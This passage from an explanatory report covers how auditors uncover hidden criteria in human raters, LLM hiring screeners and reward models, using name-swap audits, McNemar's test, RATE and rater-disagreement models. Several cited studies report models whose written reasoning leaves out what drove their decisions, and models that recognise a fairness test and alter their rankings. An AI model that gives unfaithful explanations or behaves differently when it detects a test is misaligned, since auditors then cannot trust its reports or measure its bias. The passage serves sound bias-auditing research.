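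Participants' accuracy in the studies of homes and films ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including people's own ratings of their insight, reliably predicted it. An auditor therefore can't identify trustworthy accounts by asking evaluators how well they know themselves. The participants also worked from a list of features few people would be ashamed to use, such as the quality of a kitchen. The results are good evidence that people can report how they weighed criteria they acknowledge, but they don't show that people would report a criterion they hadn't acknowledged.

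### A language model in the recruiter's place

The same method works on a model, which can judge far more cases than a person can. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer versions. The researchers work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers that used this model. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 job descriptions, using every combination of the chosen features (a full factorial design). The model scored all 172,800 pairings three times, rating the probability of hiring from 0 to 10.

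Hoffmann and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each departure from an ideal profile changed the score. The table shows the largest effect they found for each of eight features.

| Departure from the ideal profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client asked for | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.69 |
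| Daily rate different from the client's €400 | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name instead of a European man's | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name instead of a European man's | +0.001 (not significant) |

A weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in scores. A more flexible model that also allowed for combinations of features explained 93%, so the weighted sum seems to leave out few important combinations.

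The penalty on daily rates includes an unstated criterion. The job description offered €400 a day, and the model marked down freelancers who asked for less as well as those who asked for more. In one explanation it wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profile already listed the freelancer's years of experience.

Names had almost no effect on average, but their effect varied with the rest of the profile. With an otherwise ideal profile, an Arabic man's name lowered the score by 0.026. It also reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.071 and increased the penalty for having no reputation by 0.068. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That is too strong for differences of a few hundredths of a point, when scores typically varied by 1.3 points. Their statement that weak signals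 penalize minority candidates more is only partly right, since the penalty for inexperience was smaller with an Arabic man's name.

Other settings gave less reassuring results. Names and education carried more weight when the model ranked three profiles against each other instead of scoring them one at a time. Women's names significantly lowered the average score for jobs writing web content. An auditor should therefore repeat the test for each job and in the format the employer uses.

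### Asking a model for its criteria

Hoffmann and colleagues did not ask Gemini to state its weights, so their study covers only the weights revealed by its scores. The prompt did ask for a short justification, but the model wrote it after the score, so the justification can't have influenced the score.

Other studies have found that the reasons language models give for their answers can differ from what determines those answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, even when they wrote out their reasoning first, and the reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. As in the stockings study, position influenced the choice, but the explanation cited something else.

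Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, tested eight models trained to avoid prejudice. Although such models can answer direct questions about social groups without prejudice, the eight tested still linked the groups with stereotyped words and favoured stereotyped choices in decision tasks. An auditor who only asks a model whether it considers race will therefore learn little about how it ranks applicants.

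### What a model's weights reveal about its evaluators

The weights in the Malt study describe Gemini, not Malt's clients. Gemini learned from a vast range of text and from later training by Google, so nobody can attribute its penalty for low rates to a particular group of recruiters. A model trained only on one panel's decisions gives stronger evidence of that panel's criteria, but even its weights may differ from the panel's.

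Suppose a model is trained on the decisions of the evaluator who gave test scores a weight of 0.45 and prestige 0.35, but isn't shown the university. The model gives test scores a weight of 0.66. A factorial test would correctly measure that weight and find zero weight for prestige, but neither figure would describe the evaluator. If the training labels came from several evaluators, the model's weights may be an average that fits none of them. A language model can also retain preferences from its earlier training, as Christian and colleagues found with reward models. And a full factorial design produces unusual combinations, such as a highly experienced developer with no reputation, where the model may be extrapolating to cases the evaluators never judged.

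To learn about the people, an auditor has to give them the same cases. Hoffmann and colleagues propose doing this with recruiters. Because recruiters may not take imaginary applicants seriously, the researchers would tell them that the profiles are artificial but that their ratings will determine which real freelancers the platform recommends to them. Careless or insincere ratings would then lead to worse recommendations. The researchers have not reported running this experiment, so it remains unknown whether recruiters also penalise a low daily rate.

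## Counterfactual audits of people and models

Hoffmann and colleagues plan to tell recruiters that the applicants are artificial. Economists who study discrimination usually keep that secret: they send invented applications to real employers and see who gets a reply. Their method is a *counterfactual audit*, in which the auditor changes one feature of a case, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the decision changes. Joe Collier's test at St George's was a small, rough version. It used one form and changed the applicant's sex and ethnic origin together, so it could not separate their effects. A full audit has five steps:

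1. Choose a feature and the words that will signal it, such as a name that suggests an ethnic origin.
2. Make two versions of each case that differ only in those words.
3. Give both versions to the evaluator or the model, either separately or in random order.
4. Count the pairs in which only the first version succeeds, and the pairs in which only the second does.
5. Test whether the difference between the two counts is larger than chance would produce.

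Matched pairs avoid a weakness of policy capturing, where leaving university prestige out of the regression distorted the weight on test scores. Both versions in a pair have the same prestige, whether or not the auditor recorded it.

### Invented résumés and real employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so they usually sent each employer four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Across employers, the same résumé sometimes carried a Black name and sometimes a white one, so differences in quality evened out between the two groups of names.

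Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé increased callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for Black names. Employers who said they were equal opportunity employers treated Black applicants no better than other employers did, so their stated criterion was of little use in predicting their decisions.

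For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, a day or two apart, with a Black name and a white name in each pair. About a quarter of the applications got a reply, and a Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

The average hid large differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women got replies equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pooled all the companies would have found no sex discrimination. Kline and colleagues could detect it because they aimed to send 1,000 applications to each company.

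### Counting the pairs that change

A language model normally keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can give it exactly the same résumé under two names. Suppose the auditor does this with 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | Second version advanced | Second version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **First version advanced** | 430 | 70 |
| **First version rejected** | 40 | 460 |

The model advanced 500 first versions and 470 second versions, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 890 pairs with matching decisions give no information about which version it favours. If the feature had no effect, each of the other 110 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* measures how far the result is from an even split:

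(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 = 8.2

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about four times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.004). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 5 points. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 500 out of 1,000 with 470 out of 1,000 would get a p-value of about 0.18 and probably miss the effect.

The test assumes the pairs are independent. If several pairs use the same job advertisement, the auditor should treat them as a group when calculating the margin of error.

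Some of the 110 changes may have nothing to do with the feature, because many models give different answers to identical requests. The auditor can measure this by running one version twice. If 80 of 1,000 decisions change between the two runs, most of the 110 changes are probably random too. Randomness would still not explain why 70 of the changes went one way and only 40 the other.

A gap of zero can also hide changes in individual decisions. If only the first version succeeded in 200 pairs and only the second in another 200, McNemar's statistic would be zero, although the decision had changed in 400 pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four language models. Changing the applicant's name barely affected the facts in the summaries but did affect the evaluative wording, mostly in the most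 extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently harming one group. An auditor should therefore report how many decisions changed as well as the gap.

### Name-swapping audits of language models

Audits of language models have produced conflicting results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the basic details of real job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, and asked for a yes or no on each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.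 Most of the later models also favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their only evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5-turbo.

The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no racial gap when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, despite the same instructions. One smaller model's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants and women.

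Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description, which the researchers suspected of causing the gap, made little difference. The gap disappeared when the leading models reasoned in writing before they answered, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

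Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups, of which about two would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold if there were no bias. After correcting for this, they found no significant differences. In hiring, where the models ranked four candidates at a time, the results were consistent with a penalty of at most about 0.05 of a place. These results are compatible with the findings of Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and simple prompts had produced little bias in the earlier study too.

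Several of their checks would improve any audit:

- **Plant a known bias.** They added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.
- **Vary the order.** Being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect in the rankings.
- **Disguise the test.** When all four résumés were identical except for the names, the models ranked every group as a tie. Asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. When the researchers mixed candidates of different quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.
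- **Check that the groups still match.** In one subset of the data, new instructions seemed to cost Black applicants 0.32 points on a five-point scale. In fact, the Black names in that subset were attached to weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect was 0.01.

The most recent of these audits seems to show the opposite gender effect. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, with each model acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, average estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions of the résumés.

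The difference may arise because a model can favour women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them, or because the male and female versions of the résumés differed in more than the name. One résumé described a "technical" professional in its male version and an "understanding" one in its female version. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

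### Correcting for a rewrite that changes too much

Keita and colleagues changed the descriptions on purpose, but auditors of reward models often change extra features by accident. They can't test for something like a confident tone by swapping a word or two, so they usually ask a language model to rewrite the whole answer, and it may also correct spelling, tidy the grammar or change the length.

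*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. It tested whether beginning a review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it should not. The researchers first added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each of these to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the errors as well. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if beginning with a vowel had lowered it by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

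Their correction, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), uses this second rewrite. It ignores the original's score and compares the two rewrites, since the rewriter has tidied both. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a reward model responds to a confident tone:

| Version | Confident tone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | No | 5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | 6.1 |

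Confidence raises the score by 0.5, from 5.6 for the first rewrite to 6.1 for the second. Comparing the original, which scores 5.0, with the less confident first rewrite makes confidence seem to lower the score by 0.6, because the first rewrite was also tidied. The original and the second rewrite are both confident, so the difference of 1.1 between them is the effect of tidying, which outweighed the effect of tone in the comparison with the first rewrite.

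The difference for a single answer is too noisy to rely on, so the auditor averages it over many answers. The auditor should also take some answers that lack a confident tone, add one and then remove it, because adding a feature may have a different effect from removing it. The extra rewriting is cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

They prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must be the same whether it adds or removes the feature. Second, those changes must affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. Correcting spelling probably meets the first assumption, but other changes may not. If the rewriter also added useful detail worth 0.3 points whenever it made an answer more confident, the true effect of confidence in the example would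 be 0.2, not 0.5. Length is especially difficult because a rewriter can hardly lengthen an answer without adding content.

In the vowel test, the corrected estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong. They also applied the method to several leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Some reported length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

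### Testing an explanation in both directions

RATE measures the effect of a feature the auditor has already named. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest the features. The model reads two answers to the same question and proposes features that could explain why a reward model scored one higher. A second language model then adds a suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. *RewardExplainer* accepts the explanation only if adding the feature raises the first answer's score and removing it lowers the other's.

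In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed explanation was that the better answer responded directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Removing the direct opening from the better answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8, so the explanation passed the test. But the weaker answer had confusingly suggested that cattle have wings, and the new sentence also made it clearer that they can't fly, which may account for part of the gain.

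The developers first trained the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. They then trained it to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that did not. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. The ranges below cover all three reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three underlying language models.

| Source of the explanations | Adding the feature raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both |
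|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of features | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage of training only | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% |
| RewardExplainer, fully trained | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

The second stage of training clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. Passing is fairly weak evidence, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If each edit were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, about a quarter of explanations would pass both tests by chance.

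Testing both adding and removing a feature gives some protection against a rewriter that improves every text it edits, because the score would rise even when the feature was removed. But these improvements can also make a correct explanation fail the test. In the RATE example, removing the confident tone raised the score from 5.0 to 5.6, so RewardExplainer would have rejected confidence as an explanation, even though the corrected effect of confidence was positive. To limit this problem, He and colleagues told the rewriter to change as little as possible and to leave existing mistakes alone.

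They also retrained the reward models much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had, using features that, judging by the explanations, raised scores without improving answers. One model's score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations.

### What else the changed feature signals

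Changing a single detail may change more than one of an evaluator's beliefs about a person. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 names. Respondents tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. When respondents knew the person's degree, they still associated Black names with a lower class, although the difference was much smaller for graduates of elite universities. An employer who rejects a résumé with a Black name may therefore be reacting to presumed class as well as to race.

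Bertrand and Mullainathan considered this objection. They found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the average education of mothers who gave their children that name. An address in a wealthier neighbourhood helped Black applicants no more than white ones, though it should have helped them more if employers were mainly worried about class. Kline and colleagues found no detectable difference between individual first names within each race and sex.

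These checks make it unlikely that class explains the whole gap, but class may still explain part of it. Crabtree and colleagues point out that people often misjudge economic reality, so mothers' actual education may not match what an employer imagines. If employers associate all distinctively Black names with a lower class, comparing those names with each other won't reveal it. Choosing names with higher-class associations creates another problem. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was one that highly educated Black mothers choose more often, such as Jalen or Nia.

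Other features are even harder to change without changing something else. Kline and colleagues signalled age through the year of high-school graduation and found that applicants over 40 got slightly fewer replies. But every applicant had only two or three previous jobs, which may look normal at 25 but odd at 55. Giving the older applicants longer careers would have changed their experience as well as their age.

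When an auditor can look inside a model, its internal activity may help separate the possible causes of a preference. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so the preference could have had another cause. The researchers used separate data to identify the pattern of activity inside the models that distinguished Black people from white people. They then set it to a neutral value while the models judged the résumés. This removed most of the preference, which suggests that race was the main cause.

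An audit also tests only the features that someone thought to change. Swapping names would not have revealed that Gemini penalized freelancers with low daily rates. RewardExplainer adds more features to test, but only ones that a language model can name after reading two answers.

### Giving people and the model the same pairs

Like the weights in the Malt study, a model's audit does not establish what any group of recruiters favours. The 2.1-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions matches the one that Kline and colleagues found among employers, but this may be a coincidence. Gao and colleagues used different applications and job postings, and nothing suggests that the model had learned from those employers' decisions. Several later models favoured Black applicants, the opposite of what the field experiments found.

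As with reward models, comparing people with the model properly requires giving both the same pairs. Each person should see only one version of a case, because anyone who saw both would probably guess the purpose. Different people therefore judge the two versions, and their ordinary disagreements add noise.

Suppose the auditor gives the 1,000 pairs from the earlier example to recruiters. They advance only the first version in 200 pairs and only the second in 170. The gap is 3 points, the same as the model's, but McNemar's statistic is 900/370 = 2.4 and p is about 0.12. An auditor who looked only at statistical significance would conclude that the model has a bias and the recruiters don't.

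Based on the confidence intervals, the model's gap is probably between 1 and 5 points and the recruiters' between about −1 and 7, so the recruiters may have a larger bias than the model, a smaller one or none. With recruiters this inconsistent, the auditor would need about 3,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap.

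## What disagreement between raters shows

In a counterfactual audit, disagreement between recruiters is a nuisance that the auditor overcomes by testing more pairs. But raters can also disagree because they apply different criteria, and the pattern of their disagreement then helps to reveal those criteria. If one rater regularly chooses answers with bullet points and another avoids them, both are responding to something their instructions never mentioned. Developers lose this information when they keep only the majority's choice.

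### Separating inconsistency from different criteria

1. Record who made each judgment. An anonymous code for each rater is enough.
2. Have several raters judge the same cases, and have each rater judge some cases twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer.
3. Assign cases to raters at random. Otherwise a rater who happens to get weak applications will look strict.
4. Compare how often raters contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other.
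5. Look for features of the cases, such as length or formatting, that explain the stable differences between raters.

Suppose two raters choose differently in 30% of pairs, while a rater who sees the same pairs again a week later changes their choice in 20%. The two rates would be equal if all raters had the same tendencies, so raters' own inconsistency accounts for two thirds of the disagreement and stable differences between raters account for the other third.

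Raters can disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices were more consistent when the rater had first called one answer "much better", so the researchers tested models only on those pairs.

Repeating items to check a rater's consistency adds fairly little work. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater who is consistent 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank the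 other raters.

Random assignment matters because raters' habits can look like properties of the cases. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analysed scores for 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in crowdworkers' scores, no more than expected by chance. Differences between the articles explained 11% to 16% of the variation in crowdworkers' scores, against about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers seem to have reacted to the article instead of the summary, but the same pattern could arise if a few workers rated all the summaries of an article, because their strictness would look like an effect of the article.

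### A separate weight for each rater

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for stable differences in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, which records who made each choice. They used software to find features that distinguished the answers in each pair, then fitted a *random-slope model* for each feature:

P(rater r chooses answer A) = logit⁻¹(α + βᵣ·z + γ·ℓ)

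Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, in standard deviations, and ℓ is the difference in length. Each rater r has their own weight βᵣ, while α and γ are the same for everyone. In the model, the raters' weights follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ. This means τ measures how much the raters differ, whereas an ordinary regression estimates one weight for everyone.

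The researchers first estimated a weight for each rater separately. These estimates vary more than the true weights do because each contains some error, so the researchers then subtracted the variance due to this error. For example, if the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.50 and a typical standard error of 0.27, τ, the estimated standard deviation of the true weights, would be √(0.50² − 0.27²), or about 0.42.

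| Feature of the answer | Average weight (β) | Spread between raters (τ) | Raters with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or social criticism | +0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | about 40% |

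Most raters disliked paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred them to lists. A reward model that learns a single weight would favour lists for everyone. The other percentages in the table follow from β and τ in the same way as the 18%. They don't show how strongly raters felt, so they need to be read alongside the weights. In the last row, raters split almost evenly over outdoor activities, but hardly any of them cared much.

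The 18% is the part of the fitted bell curve that lies above zero, not a count of raters who clearly preferred paragraphs, and it may overstate their number. A rater who often chooses at random will have a weight close to zero. If all raters disliked paragraphs but some were less consistent than others, their weights would be spread out below zero, and a bell curve fitted to them could still extend above zero.

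The differences between raters seem to be stable, whatever their cause. When the researchers used 16 of a rater's conversations to adjust only the weight on paragraphs, they predicted that rater's other choices slightly better. The weight also varied with raters' age and education.

Individual weights can reveal differences that average scores hide. *Who and What?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which more conservative raters judged anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but judged texts in African American English more toxic. If their scores were averaged over both kinds of text, these raters might look no stricter than anyone else.

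*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference and estimates how reliably each rater identifies it. This is reasonable when one answer is plainly better, but it treats a rater's preference for paragraphs as a mistake.

### Interview graders in two countries

Differences between graders also matter in hiring. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, asked 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India to grade recorded interviews with Indian job applicants. The Indian graders had experience in human resources. Each grader received three of 100 interviews at random and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the likelihood of hiring each applicant. The graders also answered questionnaires about their attitudes and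 how they made decisions.

In both countries, graders gave higher hiring scores if they trusted their feelings more or tried to find the best option instead of settling for a good one. Graders with more elitist views also gave higher scores, which the researchers had not expected. Other results differed by country. More patriotic graders gave lower scores in the United States, and stronger supporters of women's rights gave lower scores in India. The paper is inconsistent on numeracy. More numerate American graders gave higher scores according to one passage and lower scores according to another.

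The researchers assigned interviews at random, so these differences probably don't come from some graders seeing better applicants. But some people tend to pick high numbers on any rating scale, which would raise both their questionnaire scores and their hiring scores. That could explain the puzzling result for elitism, though not the negative results. Data quality is also a concern because only 317 of the 1,133 Indian graders passed the attention checks. The researchers kept all the graders and report that the results did not depend on who passed. The hiring-test company Aspiring Minds, where two of the researchers worked, supplied the interviews.

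Most of these results concern leniency, which can distort a model's training data if different applicants get different graders. But leniency does not reveal a different criterion, since a grader who scores everyone half a point higher may still rank applicants as other graders do. The effect of elitist views among the Indian graders comes closer to revealing one, because it depended strongly on the applicant's gender. Each grader saw only three interviews, once each, so the study cannot estimate individual graders' weights or separate stable differences between graders from inconsistency.

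### How little demographics explain

Raters' age, sex or ethnicity usually explains little of their disagreement, though auditors often look at these first. In the HUMAINE project, people talk to two unnamed chatbots and say which was better overall and on four specific qualities. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers about 50,000 decisive votes by people in Britain and the United States up to June 2026. It reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in how its customers choose them. The report's supporting figures concern the length of raters' comments and their style of judging, rather than which chatbot they chose.

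To describe judging styles, Prolific compared each person's overall choice with their four other ratings. In about 42% of votes, all or nearly all of those ratings favoured the chosen chatbot. In 41%, some favoured it and the rest were ties, and in 17%, at least one favoured the other chatbot. People repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. Prolific treats this as evidence of stable judging styles, but it may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

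Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similarly small demographic effects in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They examined three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

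In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%. The figures for traits are low partly because the researchers chose requests that ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, so most of the variation came from the requests.

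Small effects on individuals can still change group results. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of HUMAINE, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found that a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. The differences were smaller for political affiliation (1.5 places) and ethnicity (1.3). One Mistral model ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

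Such shifts can occur even when a trait explains only 1% of the variation in votes. Suppose 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y, and the two groups are the same size. Age then explains 1% of the variation, because the squared distance of each group from the average, 0.05², is 1% of the total variance of 0.25. An auditor who knew a rater's age could predict their vote correctly only 55% of the time. But X still wins among younger raters and Y among older ones, so the age mix of a panel can determine what a model learns.

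### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings do not express a preference. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In each case, a rater's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of response | What it means | Example | Cases |
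|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but has to answer | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, or the task is confusing | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
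| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be fully settled | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection can't be good | 1 |

The researchers sorted the cases by their own reading of the content. They also selected the cases for inconsistency, so the counts do not show how common each kind is among all ratings. The distinction still helps auditors. Clearer instructions may fix an artifact, but no feature of a greeting will explain why someone scored it 10 once and 100 another time.

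Wording can also change a judgment. In the PluriHarms data, one rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of dropping inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data. They report that this flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. But in their appendix, which describes simulated panels of five, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% seems to combine both tests.

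The definition of "inconsistent" is a bigger problem. Nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice, so the researchers measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with a random selection of requests. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. Five requests about self-harm might range from a question about prevention to a demand for a method. By this measure, a rater who scores all five at 90 looks perfectly consistent, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent, although the second may have read them more carefully.

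The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases judgments towards leniency. It could equally mean that some people judge by topic and others by severity, in which case dropping those who judge by severity would replace one criterion with another. The researchers acknowledge they don't know whether dropping inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

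### A consistent rater who reads the instructions differently

Even a good measure of consistency misses some unstated criteria. Suppose raters are asked to choose the more "helpful" answer to a user who writes that their dog has just died. One answer explains how to arrange a cremation, and the other offers comfort. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" chooses the first. They will choose it again next week, or if the answers are swapped, or if the question is slightly reworded, and they will choose the more informative answer in similar cases.

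The rater passes all these tests because each one compares the rater's judgments with one another, and they all come from the same reading of "helpful". Comparing the rater with others can reveal the different reading. In a random-slope model, this rater would have an unusually high weight on information and perhaps a low one on comfort. The weights would not show whether the rater misunderstood the instructions or values information more.

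An auditor can find out by interviewing raters about what they took the word to mean, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, or by checking whether a more precise definition removes the disagreement. If the disagreement remains, the raters probably want different things, and better instructions alone won't reconcile them.

### How a reward model combines conflicting raters

Most reward models have no information about who made each judgment. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was using or even the day of the week. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it must combine choices made in different contexts.

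The researchers proved that standard training on preference data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers:

| Ranking | Raters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
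| A, then B, then C | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| B, then C, then A | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 140 | 40 |

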